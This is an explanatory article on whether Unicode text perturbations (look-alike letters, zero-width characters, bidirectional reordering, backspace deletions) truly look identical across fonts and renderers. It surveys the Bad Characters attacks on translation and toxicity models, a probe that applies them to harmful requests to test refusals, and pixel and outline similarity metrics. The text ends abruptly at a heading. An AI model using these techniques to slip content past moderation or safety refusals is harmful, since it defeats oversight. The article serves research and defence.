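# Do "imperceptible" Unicode text perturbations look identical in every font and renderer?

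## What happens between the stored characters and the text on a screen?

An imperceptible text perturbation changes a text's stored characters in a way that alters what a machine-learning model does with the text, while a person reading it on a screen should notice nothing. Someone might use one to get abuse past a content filter or to corrupt a machine translation. These perturbations use look-alike letters, characters with no visible shape, or control characters that reorder or remove displayed text. Whether the reader notices anything depends on the software that turns stored characters into an image, which varies from device to device.

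### Code points, encodings and glyphs

A computer stores text as numbers. Unicode, the standard that nearly all modern software follows, gives each character its own number, called a code point, written as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits. The Latin small letter "a" is U+0061. The standard has room for 1,114,112 code points, according to its design chapter, the Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*. Version 18.0, released in September 2026, assigns characters to 172,808 of them.

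An encoding turns code points into bytes. The most common is UTF-8, which 98.3 percent of websites used in July 2024 (Di Cristofaro, 2025, *Data interference*). UTF-8 uses one byte for "A", two for the pound sign, three for the euro sign and four for the mathematical double-struck "A".

The shape on the screen is a glyph, which comes from a font. The Unicode Consortium leaves glyph design to font vendors, so the stored character does not determine exactly what the letter looks like. Characters and glyphs also don't always correspond one to one. A font may join "f" and "i" into a single glyph, and one character may have several glyphs. For example, the Cyrillic letter U+043F has one customary italic form in Russia and another in Serbia.

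Different characters can also have the same glyph or nearly the same one, and the attacks depend on these characters, which are called homoglyphs. In most fonts a reader can see little or no difference between Latin "o", Cyrillic "o" and Greek omicron. Unicode gives each its own code point because they belong to three scripts and because many older encodings already had separate codes for them.

The standard also guarantees very little about appearance. If two different renderers receive the same plain text, the Unicode Consortium writes, there is "no expectation that rendered text in each instance should have the same appearance". Each renderer only has to make the text legible according to its intended reading. The passage is about ordinary typography, but it matters for attacks because the standard doesn't require two strings that look identical in one program to look identical in another.

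### From string to pixels

A renderer is the software, usually several libraries working in turn, that turns a string of code points into an image. The rendering environment is everything that determines how a string appears: the renderer, the fonts, the text size, the window width, the text direction and the platform. The stages below follow the textbook order, though real programs interleave some of them.

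**Bidirectional ordering.** Unicode text is stored in logical order, roughly the order in which someone would type it. English runs left to right and Hebrew runs right to left, so the renderer has to rearrange a line that mixes them. It uses the Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm, which relies mainly on a direction property that each character has. Where those properties aren't enough, a writer can add bidirectional controls, which are invisible characters that change the display order.

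**Splitting into runs.** The renderer next splits the text into runs, which are stretches of characters that share one font, size, script, language and direction. The phrase "a *huge* breakfast" has three runs because the middle word is italic. This example comes from the manual for HarfBuzz, an open-source library for the shaping stage described below. HarfBuzz processes each run separately and relies on other software to order the text and split it into runs.

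**Glyph lookup.** Every font contains a table, named "cmap", that maps each character's code to a glyph number in that font. Two codes may map to the same glyph. A code for which the font has no glyph should map to glyph 0, which Microsoft's description of the table reserves for a "missing character" shape. This shape is typically a box, according to Apple's *The 'cmap' table*.

Before showing the box, most renderers look for a second font that has the character, a step called **font fallback**. No single font covers all of Unicode, so this happens often. Deng, Linsky and Wright (2020), in *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning*, pooled Google's Noto fonts with the default fonts of Windows and macOS and could still draw only 116,294 of the 143,859 characters that Unicode then had. The choice of second font depends on which fonts are installed on the device. Two devices with the same main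 font can therefore draw a rarer character in different typefaces.

**Shaping** selects the final glyphs and positions them. The main function of HarfBuzz takes a font and a run of code points, and returns glyphs with their offsets and widths. It applies the font's ligatures (single glyphs for several letters) and kerning (small corrections to the space between particular pairs), and gives Arabic letters the forms that join them to their neighbours. Shaping can also combine several characters into one picture. The emoji for a face with spiral eyes is stored as a face emoji, a zero-width joiner (U+200D) and a dizziness symbol, and a font without the combined glyph shows the two pictures side by side. The program that calls HarfBuzz sets the direction, script and language, and can set a flag that makes normally hidden characters visible.

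**Line breaking.** HarfBuzz places glyphs on a single line of unlimited length, and other software decides where to break it. A break can fall inside a ligature or a joined pair, so HarfBuzz marks the places where breaking would require shaping the text again. The width of a window can therefore change the shapes of the glyphs as well as their arrangement.

Finally, a rasterizer turns the glyph outlines into pixels. At small sizes, it may first adjust the outlines to fit the pixel grid, a step called hinting. HarfBuzz can rasterize but doesn't support hinting. According to its project notes, developers who need hinting should use FreeType or Skrifa, two other font libraries.

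Three sets of software do most of this work: Apple's Core Text, Microsoft's DirectWrite, and the open-source pair of HarfBuzz, which shapes text, and FreeType, which reads fonts and draws. Which one handles a message depends on the application as well as the operating system. Chrome and Firefox use HarfBuzz on every platform, so the same message on a Mac can pass through Core Text in the built-in applications and through HarfBuzz in a browser. HarfBuzz also integrates with Core Text and DirectWrite and can pass work to them.

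The engines mostly render plain English the same way, apart from small differences in spacing and edge smoothing. HarfBuzz's developers copied Microsoft's shaping closely, sometimes including its bugs. The engines are more likely to differ on rare characters and unusual control sequences, which are what an attacker inserts.

### What the model receives

A language model processes text without rendering it, so fonts and glyphs don't affect its input unless someone gives a screenshot to a model that accepts images. A tokenizer splits the stored string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model receives the number assigned to each token. Two strings that look alike to a person can therefore be quite different inputs to the model.

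*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) presents a family of attacks that exploit the difference between stored characters and displayed text, and describes how they affect the input of the models of that time. A zero-width character inside a word can make the tokenizer split it into several shorter words. A homoglyph turns a common word into one that appears rarely or never in the model's training data, and a tokenizer with no entry for it substitutes a generic "unknown" token. Control characters can reorder or hide letters on the screen, but the model still receives all the letters in their stored order. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a taxonomy of attacks on automated fact-checkers, also explains that these changes mainly break tokenization.

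Many newer language models use tokenizers that can fall back on single bytes, so they never need the "unknown" token. These tokenizers split an altered word into an unusual series of small tokens instead of a familiar one. How much this changes the output depends on the model.

Other software that works on stored text can also treat strings that look the same as different. When Boucher and colleagues first searched Google for "The meaning of life", they got about 990 million results. The same phrase with 250 copies of U+200D added looked no different but returned no results.

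### Four classes of perturbation

Boucher and colleagues sort the changes into four classes, and TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks on language models, implements the same four.

The simplest perturbation replaces a character with a homoglyph, a different character that looks the same or nearly the same. At the time of testing, Google Translate's English-to-Russian model rendered "paypal" as "PayPal". When a Cyrillic "а" (U+0430) replaced a Latin "a", the model produced the Russian word for "father".

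Zero-width characters are designed to have no visible glyph and take up no horizontal space. In one test, a model judged whether "Oh, what a fool I feel!" contradicted "I am beyond proud." Adding five zero-width spaces (U+200B) to the first sentence lowered its contradiction score from 99.8 percent to 0.3 percent.

A reordering attack uses bidirectional control characters to display text in a different order from the one in which it is stored. In one example, the stored text is "Send money to account", followed by U+202E, which forces the characters after it to run right to left, and then "4321". The reader sees account 1234, but the French translation had the digits in the stored order, 4321.

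Deletions use control characters such as the backspace, U+0008. The attacker adds a stray letter and follows it with a backspace, which should remove the letter from view. Adding a few such pairs to "You are a coward and a fool" lowered a toxicity detector's score from 96.8 percent to 8.2 percent. None of the rendering stages above removes a preceding letter, so deletions work only where something else does, such as a terminal that moves its cursor back and writes over the letter. The paper's companion website, *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*, calls deletions platform-dependent and gives Python's print() function as a setting where they work.

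### One word in three versions

Three versions of the word "paypal" show where problems can arise. The first is plain, the second replaces the first "a" with U+0430 (the Cyrillic letter "а"), and the third inserts U+200B (a zero-width space) between "pay" and "pal".

| Version | Stored code points | Number of code points | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | U+0070 U+0061 U+0079 U+0070 U+0061 U+006C | 6 | 6 |
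| Cyrillic "а" | U+0070 U+0430 U+0079 U+0070 U+0061 U+006C | 6 | 7 |
| Zero-width space | U+0070 U+0061 U+0079 U+200B U+0070 U+0061 U+006C | 7 | 9 |

A program may change the stored characters before rendering them. Boucher and colleagues point out that most browsers convert a web address containing Cyrillic letters to a plain-ASCII form called Punycode, so "paypal.com" with two Cyrillic letters appears in the address bar as "xn--pypl-53dc.com". In an email or a comment box, the string usually goes to the renderer unchanged.

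Bidirectional ordering treats the three versions alike, because Latin and Cyrillic both run left to right and U+200B has no direction of its own. The versions can first differ when the renderer splits the text into runs. If it separates scripts, it divides the Cyrillic version into "p", "а" and "ypal". It keeps the plain version whole, and also the one with U+200B, because that character belongs to no particular script.

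Glyph lookup can cause the most visible errors in the Cyrillic version. If the font maps U+0061 and U+0430 to the same glyph, or to two identical ones, the Cyrillic letter looks the same as the Latin one. If the designer drew the Cyrillic letter separately, it may be slightly wider or rounder. If the font has no Cyrillic, the renderer uses a fallback font, and the reader sees one "a" from a different typeface, perhaps heavier or taller than its neighbours.

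U+200B can fail here as well. The font may contain an empty glyph for it or have no entry for it. If there is no entry, the result depends on whether the renderer leaves the character out. Boucher and colleagues also note that a font designer can give an "invisible" character a visible shape, though they expect common fonts to respect the intent of the standard.

Shaping has smaller effects. Kerning works within a run, so a font that tightens the gap between "a" and "y" won't do so when the "а" is Cyrillic and in its own run. The letters then sit slightly further apart, even though every glyph is identical. The zero-width space may also interrupt kerning between "y" and "p", depending on whether the engine counts it as a neighbour.

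Line breaking mainly affects the third version. U+200B marks a place where a line may break, which is useful in scripts that put no spaces between words. In a wide window it does nothing. Near the right edge of a narrow one, "pay" can end one line and "pal" begin the next, with no hyphen, whereas the plain word would move to the next line whole. On a phone, the string can look normal until the owner enlarges the text.

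A tiny shift from an earlier stage can change the pixels when the text is drawn. If a letter lands a fraction of a pixel further right, the grey values along its edges may differ, so comparing screenshots would reveal a change that few readers would notice.

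## What did researchers mean by an imperceptible perturbation?

Definitions differ on whether a letter that moves by a fraction of a pixel has visibly changed. Researchers in this field rarely test this by asking readers. According to *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), an attack must escape human notice, but checking this with people is inefficient and expensive, so researchers use a substitute that a program can compute. For images, they usually limit how much pixel values may change, but text has no equally accepted substitute.

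### The two-part definition

Boucher and colleagues call a change to the encoding of a string imperceptible if it meets either of two conditions:

1. A standards-compliant renderer displays the changed string exactly like the original.
2. The visible difference is subtle enough to "go unnoticed by the average human reader using common fonts".

The researchers allow two machine tests in place of the human reader in the second condition. One test checks whether a computer vision model can tell images of the two strings apart. The other sets a maximum for the difference between matching pixels. The researchers don't specify the model or the maximum, and they didn't apply either test to the attacks they generated.

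The first condition only makes sense when comparing two strings in one rendering environment, because the Unicode standard allows the same string to look different in different programs. The words "standards-compliant" also exclude many failures. The Unicode Consortium's *Display of Unsupported Characters* advises that a renderer that doesn't support a zero-width joiner or a bidirectional control should show nothing and leave no gap. A program that draws a box for the zero-width joiner (U+200D) goes against this advice, so the box isn't a counterexample to the definition, even though the reader sees it. Boucher and colleagues write that they mostly disregard bugs in Unicode software, but an attacker has to consider them because the reader may be using the affected software.

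The second condition leaves open which fonts are common, how long the reader looks and whether anyone has warned them. It also matters whether the reader knows the script. In one of the paper's scenarios, a government hides incitement to violence from a social media company whose moderators don't know the language. A moderator who can't read a script would probably miss a badly shaped letter that a native reader would notice.

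### What the authors assumed for each class

| Class | Dependence on font or platform, according to Boucher and colleagues | Basis for treating the change as invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | Typically independent of the font by design, but font-specific in practice | Glyphs in GNU Unifont |
| Homoglyphs | Font-specific | Unicode's list of intentional homoglyphs |
| Reorderings | Independent of the font, but dependent on the bidirectional software | A test in Chromium |
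| Deletions | Independent of the font and, in general, of the platform | No display test reported |

The Unicode Consortium publishes two lists of homoglyphs, or similar-looking characters. The shorter one contains characters that fonts should draw with the same glyph. The longer one, the confusables list, adds characters that people are likely to mix up even if their glyphs differ. Boucher and colleagues used the shorter list in their experiments, which makes it safer to assume that readers won't notice the substitutions, but they acknowledge that fonts don't have to draw these characters alike.

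A reordering attack stores two neighbouring characters in the wrong order and surrounds them with ten control characters that make them display in the right order. By nesting these swaps, the researchers' algorithm produces 2^(n−1) stored versions of a string of n characters, or 512 for a ten-character string, which should all look the same. The researchers tested this in Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based. They note that programs sometimes differ on particular control sequences, but expect most mature ones to behave similarly. A test in one browser engine is weak evidence for that.

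The assumption about deletions is the least secure. The authors argue that fonts can't affect deletions because Unicode allows no glyphs for the basic control characters, and that programs vary little in how they carry out a deletion. The second point conflicts with the warning on the paper's companion website. When the authors tested a defence that reads text back from an image, they applied the deletions and reorderings in Python before drawing the text, so the test didn't show whether a renderer would hide the deleted letters by itself.

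The paper acknowledges a practical limit on deletion attacks. Most systems don't copy deleted text to the clipboard, so an attacker generally has to submit the stored characters directly to the model. In his doctoral thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, Boucher (2024) adds that deletion control characters were designed for teletypes and punched tape. He expects a deletion attack made for a graphical interface to behave differently on punched-tape hardware, but still describes deletions as generally platform-independent.

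### Unifont as the standard of visibility

Boucher and colleagues decided which characters are invisible by looking at their glyphs in Unifont, a free font from the GNU project. They said they chose it because it covers much of Unicode, comes with common operating systems, and looks similar to other common fonts.

The third reason is doubtful. Unifoundry's download page, *GNU Unifont Latest Version*, says the glyphs are drawn on a grid 16 pixels tall and 8 or 16 pixels wide. Unifont stores one glyph per printable character, so it can't properly render scripts such as Arabic, whose letters change shape within a word. The maintainers recommend it for those scripts only as a last resort.

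Unifont is also an odd choice for judging invisible characters, because its original purpose was to show something meaningful for every code point. Unifoundry lists complete coverage of the block that contains U+200B, U+200C and U+200D, but doesn't state whether their glyphs are blank or visible. The answer may depend on the build. Until May 2025, the default builds had glyphs for variation selectors, which also have no appearance of their own. The maintainers then kept these glyphs only in the sample builds. Boucher and colleagues cite the font as of August 2021 without giving a version or build, so it is unclear what Unifont would have drawn for the three zero-width characters in their experiments.

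Whether a character is visible depends on the renderer as well as the font, because a renderer can ignore the font's glyph. In a bug report on Pango, the text-layout library of the GNOME desktop, Esfahbod (2006) wrote that Pango replaced zero-width characters with an empty glyph whatever the font contained. Maxfield (2017), in *Perform special handling for whitespace and control characters*, explained that WebKit, the browser engine behind Safari, looked for a font with the character and drew whatever glyph it found. If a font had a visible glyph for U+200B, the character would therefore have been invisible in Pango and visible in WebKit.

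### No test with human readers

The 2021 paper does not report a test with human readers in its main text or its six appendices. The appendices contain further attack results, sample translations and two algorithms.

The paper does include two demonstrations: an opening question about whether a Latin "x" and its Cyrillic look-alike appear the same to the reader, and a title containing 1,000 invisible characters. These show that the effect can work on one page in one font. The second isn't fully reliable even there, because some PDF viewers remove the invisible characters before rendering, as Boucher notes in his thesis.

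The attack program doesn't check appearance either. It tries many combinations of changes and keeps those that most alter the model's output or most slow the model down. The paper describes the result as "visually identical" to the original, but no step compares the two images, so the claim depends entirely on the assumption that every change in the chosen class is invisible. One such change was enough to significantly degrade the vulnerable models of 2021, and three broke most of them.

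### Can an attacker add changes without limit?

In image attacks, the perturbation budget also limits visibility, because larger changes to the pixels are easier to see. The budget in the 2021 paper instead counts changes to the stored text, where one unit is a zero-width character, a homoglyph, a swap, or a letter with its backspace. Budgets went up to 5 in the main experiments and 10 in a comparison with older attacks, and the paper states that the budget could be "arbitrarily increased without visual effect". Boucher's thesis is more emphatic, describing such changes as "human-imperceptible at any budget".

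This can be true only if a single change has no visible effect, and some classes of perturbation come closer to that than others.

Zero-width characters come closest to being imperceptible in every font and renderer. If a renderer gives U+200C no glyph and no width, a thousand copies take up no more space than one. But U+200C can still change how the characters around it are drawn. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (Wen, Zhu and Chen, 2024) points out that it separates two characters that a ligature would otherwise join. In a font that joins "f" and "i", a U+200C between them can change the picture. In such a renderer, position therefore matters more than number. The 1,000 characters in the title of *Bad Characters* all come directly after the word "Bad", where there is no ligature to break. An attack that scatters them through words is more likely to cause a visible change. In a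 program that draws each one as a box, a larger perturbation budget also adds more boxes.

Reorderings and deletions also tend to either work completely or fail completely. If the software handles one swap correctly, it should handle another next to it. Nesting is limited, though, because the Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm allows at most 125 levels. More deletions can be added wherever the software removes the letters, but elsewhere each one leaves a stray letter visible.

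The claim is weakest for homoglyphs. If the font uses the same glyph for both characters, and spacing doesn't change, an attacker can replace every letter that has a counterpart. If the glyphs differ slightly, each replacement gives the reader another chance to notice. If the reader notices each replacement independently with probability p, the probability of missing all n is (1 − p)^n. With p at 2 percent, a reader would miss all of five replacements about 90 percent of the time, but all of fifty only about 36 percent of the time. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a reader who notices one odd letter will probably look for others, which makes many replacements even riskier.

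In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) altered nearly every character of a homework question. The text became hard for people to read, but popular chatbots could still answer it.

### How later papers and tools used the idea

*Fall of Giants* (2021) made the assumption two months before Boucher and colleagues published their definition. It identified 24 zero-width characters for use in attacks and stated that humans can't perceive them. A year later, *Fact-Saboteurs* adopted the four-class attack and described its results as "indistinguishable sentences", without limiting the claim to particular fonts or software.

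Wen and colleagues applied the four classes to computer code in 2024. They asked OpenAI models whether a piece of JavaScript matched its description, and altered only the code. Their standard, which they call "true imperceptibility", was stricter than the 2021 one. The altered code must be visually and semantically indistinguishable from the original, without even small differences that a reader might overlook. They therefore left out the confusables list, arguing that the similarity of its characters is subjective and depends on the font. They kept the list of intentional homoglyphs, although a font can draw those differently too.

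Wen and colleagues list identical rendering as a property of all their perturbations, but their procedure doesn't include rendering the code or showing it to anyone. Such a check could have mattered, because they describe reversing a stretch of code and placing U+202E, the right-to-left override, at both ends. Under the Bidirectional Algorithm, the character that ends an override is U+202C, not a second U+202E. If their program follows the description, any remaining code on the same line would also run backwards. Brackets inside the reversed stretch would face the wrong way as well, because the algorithm mirrors them in right-to-left text. Brackets are common in JavaScript, and Wen and colleagues altered up to 100 percent of the code.

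Alexander and colleagues wanted to help teachers write homework questions that students can read but chatbots answer wrongly, so they looked for homoglyphs that are "easily readable by humans" but that chatbots don't recognise. They asked the chatbots about each candidate to check whether they recognised it, but they describe no comparable test with human readers. They found that one look-alike for the digit "7" looks quite different from it, and chose another that they considered easy to read.

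They also write that their changes are not noticeable to the human eye, which is a stronger claim than that the text is readable. A student can recognise an oddly shaped 7 as a 7 and still see that something is wrong with it. That does little harm when the aim is to have students solve the problem themselves, though a student who notices could retype the digit before asking a chatbot. The difference between readable and unnoticeable matters much more to someone trying to get abuse past a moderator.

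The word "imperceptible" is also used in software tools. TextAttack labels its version of the 2021 attacks "Imperceptible Perturbations". garak, an open-source program that tests language models for weaknesses, has a probe called BadCharacters that applies all four classes to harmful requests and checks whether the model still refuses. By default it makes one change per request. Users can set the budget, the classes and the number of positions to try, but not a font or renderer. Nobody needs to read the altered requests, so a model can fail the test because of a change that would be obvious on a screen.

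## How can software measure whether two renderings look alike?

Boucher and colleagues allowed machine tests in place of a human reader. In these tests, a program draws the original and altered strings in the same rendering environment and compares the images. If every pixel matches, nobody can see a difference in that environment. If some pixels differ, the program needs a score for the size of the difference and a threshold at which a reader would notice it.

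### Pixel difference and overlap

The simplest score counts the pixels that differ. Suzuki and colleagues used one in ShamFinder, a 2019 system for detecting look-alike web addresses. According to *From CT scanners to confusable characters*, by the software developer paultendo, ShamFinder drew characters in Unifont on a 32-by-32-pixel grid and called two characters homoglyphs if they differed by four pixels or fewer. It found 13,208 such pairs among 52,457 characters. Unifont's own grid is only 16 pixels tall, so if the program doubled each glyph, four pixels correspond to one pixel of the original. Letters that differ slightly in a smooth font may be identical on such a coarse grid.

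A related score, intersection over union (IoU), measures overlap by dividing the number of pixels dark in both glyphs by the number dark in at least one. *Whisper visual-confusables (v1.0)* (2026), a dataset from the security company Whisper Security, gives IoU scores for pairs from Unicode's confusables list, drawn in the fonts that browsers use for the address bar on Android, Apple and Windows devices. It separates near-identical pairs from those that would fool only someone reading quickly at the size drawn. Only 400 of its 2,402 pairs are confusable in all three sets of fonts.

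Three tiny glyphs show how these scores behave. Glyph B is glyph A with one pixel missing, and glyph C is glyph A moved one pixel to the right.

```
   A         B         C
. # # .   . # # .   . . # #
. # # .   . # # .   . . # #
. # # .   . # # .   . . # #
. # # .   . # . .   . . # #
```

| Comparison | Pixels that differ | IoU | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 of 16 | 0.875 | 0.874 |
| A and C | 8 of 16 | 0.333 | 0 |

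All three scores rate the damaged stroke as a much better match than the slightly shifted intact stroke, though a reader would probably say the opposite. The example exaggerates the effect because one pixel is a quarter of the image's width, but shifting a real letter by a fraction of a pixel also changes its grey edges.

### How SSIM works

The last column gives the structural similarity index, or SSIM, a widely used score for comparing a picture with a modified copy. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes it as a measure of perceived similarity based on luminance, contrast and structure. Its standard formula is:

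SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average pixel values of the two images, and σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, which measure contrast. The covariance σ₁₂ measures how closely the images' light and dark areas line up. The small constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero where an image is blank.

We can compare A and B by counting each dark pixel as 1 and each white pixel as 0, treating the whole image as one window and ignoring the constants. Glyph A has 8 dark pixels out of 16, so its average is 0.5 and its variance is 0.25. Glyph B has 7, so its average is 0.4375 and its variance is 0.2461. Seven pixels are dark in both, so the covariance is 7/16 − 0.5 × 0.4375 = 0.21875.

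- Luminance: 2 × 0.5 × 0.4375 / (0.5² + 0.4375²) = 0.991
- Contrast and structure: 2 × 0.21875 / (0.25 + 0.2461) = 0.882
- SSIM: 0.991 × 0.882 = 0.874

Counting white as 1 and dark as 0 instead gives 0.876. For A and C the covariance is zero, and so is the score.

With a single window, the score is the same whichever of the eight pixels is missing, so a nick at the end of a stroke scores the same as a hole in the middle. Most programs therefore calculate SSIM in many small, overlapping windows and average the results. This takes some account of where the change is, but a window that is blank in both images scores 1, so empty space raises the average. A line of text can score very close to 1 even if one letter is clearly wrong, so the lowest score in any window is more useful than the average.

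SSIM can also give too little weight to small features that matter to a reader. The dot on an "i" may cover only 4 of the 2,304 pixels in a 48 by 48 image. In *RaySpace*, paultendo writes that a letter with a dot might score 0.85 against the same letter without one.

### Size, resolution and spacing

Programs that compare single characters often trim the empty space around each glyph and stretch the rest to fill a standard square. This makes the shapes easier to compare but discards their natural size. *When shape similarity lies* (2026), by the developer paultendo, measures the effect on confusable-vision, an open-source program that scores pairs of characters by SSIM on a 48 by 48 square. In 254 of 2,203 scored pairs, or 11.5 percent, one glyph was naturally more than twice as wide or twice as tall as the other.

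Some of these pairs had high scores. The Chinese character 丄 (U+4E04) scored 0.852 against the letter "l", although it is 8.8 times as wide. A subscript 4 scored 0.936 against an ordinary 4 more than twice its height. Such mismatches made up 5.2 percent of pairs from Unicode's confusables list, 19.4 percent of pairs that the program had discovered itself, and 43.5 percent of pairs from a separate search of Chinese and Korean characters. The problem therefore mainly affects automated searches for new homoglyphs.

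The threshold of two is lenient. paultendo chose it partly to keep cases such as "rn" for "m", where the pair of letters is 1.5 to 1.8 times as wide as the single letter. paultendo considers the other 1,949 pairs hard to tell apart in running text, but in roughly 750 of them one glyph is at least 25 percent wider than the other, and a reader could well notice that in the middle of a word.

Trimming also removes vertical position. In a font that uses the same outline for a comma and an apostrophe, the two would get a perfect score, even though the comma sits on the baseline and the apostrophe sits near the top of the line.

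Resolution affects every pixel-based score. If two letters differ by a fiftieth of their height, the difference is about a third of a pixel when they are 16 pixels tall and two pixels when they are 100. A pair that matches at normal size on a low-resolution screen may not match on a sharper one, or after the reader zooms in. The font matters even more. In *Your font choice is a security decision*, paultendo gives the SSIM of Greek rho and Latin "p" as 1.00 in Copperplate but only 0.17 in Zapfino.

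Scores for single glyphs can't detect changes in spacing. If a Cyrillic "а" has the same glyph as a Latin "a" but loses the kerning with the next letter, its glyph score is perfect even though the word looks different. Single-glyph scores also can't assess the other three classes of perturbation, because a zero-width character has no shape to compare, and reorderings and deletions affect a whole stretch of text.

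For these, the program has to compare images of the complete string. But if one letter is a pixel wider than the original, every later letter on the line moves by a pixel, and each may score badly even though its shape hasn't changed. The program can avoid this by aligning the letters before comparing them, but it should record how far it moved each one, because a large gap is visible too.

### Comparing font outlines

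A font usually stores each glyph as a set of curves. A program can compare these curves without drawing any pixels, so the result doesn't depend on resolution.

RaySpace, a method that paultendo developed for confusable-vision, passes lines through a glyph and counts how often each one crosses the outline. It uses 50 parallel lines at each of 36 angles. A line through a plain vertical stroke crosses the outline twice, and a line through the middle of an "o" crosses it four times. Crossing counts alone didn't separate "c" from "o" well, so the method also records where each crossing falls, the angle at which the line meets the outline, the width of the stroke and the depth of the space beside it.

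The method then compares two glyphs line by line. Each crossing found in only one glyph adds a large fixed penalty, so a missing dot increases the distance sharply. A distance of zero means the two sets of measurements are identical. Latin "o" and Cyrillic "о" have a distance of 0.000 in Arial and Tahoma and 0.020 in Helvetica. The method can also join the outlines of two letters and compare them with a single character. In Helvetica, it matched the Latin letters "oy" with the Cyrillic letter "ѹ" (U+0479).

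paultendo argues that outlines are more reliable than pixels, and reports that Latin "a" and Cyrillic "а" had an SSIM of only 0.41 despite having the same outline in most sans-serif fonts. The post attributes the low score to edge smoothing and alignment with the pixel grid. That explanation is incomplete. If the same software draws identical outlines at the same size and position, it produces identical pixels and an SSIM of 1. The program must have positioned the letters differently, or the score must include fonts that draw them differently. An intermediate method, which compares grids of distances to the nearest edge of the outline, gave the same pair a correlation of 0.95.

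Outline comparison also leaves out what happens after the renderer reads the font, including hinting, edge smoothing and cases where the renderer ignores the font's glyph. RaySpace measures positions relative to each glyph's own edges, so it can confuse a comma with an apostrophe, as comparing trimmed images can. It does reject pairs whose widths, including the space around the letter, differ by more than 15 percent. The post describes checks against other geometric scores but no test with readers.

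### Learned embeddings

A neural network can turn the image of a character into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a program can then measure how close two embeddings are. The hard part is training the network to give close embeddings to characters that look alike to people.

Deng and colleagues started with a network that others had trained on photographs, and adjusted it with sets of three character images. Two showed the same code point and the third showed a different one. Training made the network's outputs for the first two more similar, and its output for the third more different from them. The researchers didn't need a list of known homoglyphs, because two characters chosen at random rarely look alike. The finished network identified pairs of homoglyphs with an average precision of 0.97, where 1 means it ranks every true pair above every false one.

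That result is good for finding candidates, but the training method makes the network unreliable for measuring imperceptibility. The two images of the same code point could come from different fonts, and the researchers also moved and distorted glyphs at random, so the network learned to ignore differences in typeface, position and proportion. A reader might see those differences when a renderer takes one letter from a fallback font.

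In *Bad Characters*, Boucher and colleagues tried a simpler version of the idea. They passed Unifont's glyphs through VGG16, a network for recognising objects in photographs, and grouped the resulting embeddings. They found that well-tuned groupings resembled Unicode's own lists, but used the official lists so that their experiments could be reproduced. Networks trained only on photographs may not suit letters well. According to paultendo's summary of GlyphNet, a 2023 project, such networks reached only 63 to 67 percent accuracy on images of web addresses.

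*Quantifying Character Similarity with Vision Transformers* applies similar training to Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, using digital fonts with artificial distortions. The goal is to predict which characters a text-recognition program will mix up in scanned documents. Knowing these mistakes helps correct the program's output, but readers may mix up different characters.

### Reading the text back with OCR

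Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of text back into stored characters. If an OCR program reads the same text from the original and altered images, the two images are alike in at least that sense. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023) compares characters using a trained OCR model instead of raw pixels, because the goal is to find altered text that people can still read.

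Text can be legible even when a perturbation is visible. An OCR program should read an "a" as an "a" whether it is bold, slightly too tall or from another typeface. Deng and colleagues point out that most OCR programs recognise only a small part of Unicode, so an English one will tend to read a Cyrillic "а" as the nearest Latin letter. This helps to undo an attack but is little evidence of whether a person would have noticed it.

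Boucher and colleagues proposed OCR as a general defence against all four classes of perturbation. The system draws every incoming text as an image, reads it with OCR and passes the result to the original model, which needs no retraining. They tested this on Facebook's English-to-French translation model, using the 500 altered sentences that they had already generated for each class. The procedure had three steps:

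1. Python code carried out the instructions of the control characters, putting reordered text into its display order and removing deleted letters.
2. Pillow, a Python image library, drew the resulting text in Unifont.
3. Tesseract, an open-source OCR program that the researchers had tuned on Unifont, read the image.

The defence stopped all the zero-width, reordering and deletion attacks and most of the effect of the homoglyphs. But Tesseract sometimes misread unaltered text, which lowered the model's baseline BLEU score, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human reference, by 6.2 percent. Tesseract misread homoglyphs more often, so the protection weakened as their number increased.

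These results don't show that the altered sentences looked normal to readers. The success against reorderings and deletions came from the Python step, not OCR. For zero-width characters, either Pillow and Unifont drew nothing or Tesseract ignored what they drew, and the translation scores aren't enough to tell which.

The defence reproduces the text as the defender's software displays it, but the reader's software may use a different font, text size, image library or set of rules for control characters. In the "Send money to account" example, a reader whose program ignores the control character sees 4321, while the defended model receives 1234. A reader whose program doesn't apply backspaces sees stray letters that the defender's copy no longer contains.

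OCR can also read an image differently from people. *When Vision Fails* (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2023) found that people correctly read text with small added marks, while models defended with OCR got it wrong.

### Calibrating the scores against people

A score can test visibility only after someone has compared it with readers' judgements. *Towards an image computable visual text quality metric using deep neural networks* makes this comparison for text quality. Its score measures how differently a network trained to recognise distorted letters responds to clean and distorted text. Both this score and SSIM predicted the general trend in people's quality ratings, and the network's score sometimes did better. But a substituted letter can be sharp and still look out of place, so a measure of quality may not detect it.

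Newer image measures address some of SSIM's weaknesses. *PSIM* (2026) introduces a measure that aims to match human judgements and tolerates small shifts in position, which would help with cases such as glyphs A and C. The measure is for images in general, so its thresholds would need testing on letters. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, could compare two screenshots directly, but it would also need testing on letters.

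Glyph researchers often combine several scores. *VecGlypher* (2026), which generates glyphs with a language model, evaluates them by OCR accuracy, distance between shapes, several kinds of embedding and SSIM. It treats per-pixel error as a poor guide to human perception.

How the scores are combined depends on the purpose. *FinixDoc* (2026) compiles look-alike characters to train software that reads financial documents. For Chinese characters, it compares the images and the sequences of pen strokes, and keeps the highest score. This suits a search for characters that software might confuse, because similarity in any one respect could cause an error. The lowest score is better for showing that a change is invisible, because a reader can notice the change from a single visible difference.

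## Do homoglyphs look the same in every font?

Most homoglyphs look the same in some fonts and different in others. A smaller group, including Latin "a" and Cyrillic "а", look the same in nearly every font that contains both letters. Even these can look different when the renderer takes one letter from a second font.

### Unicode's two lists

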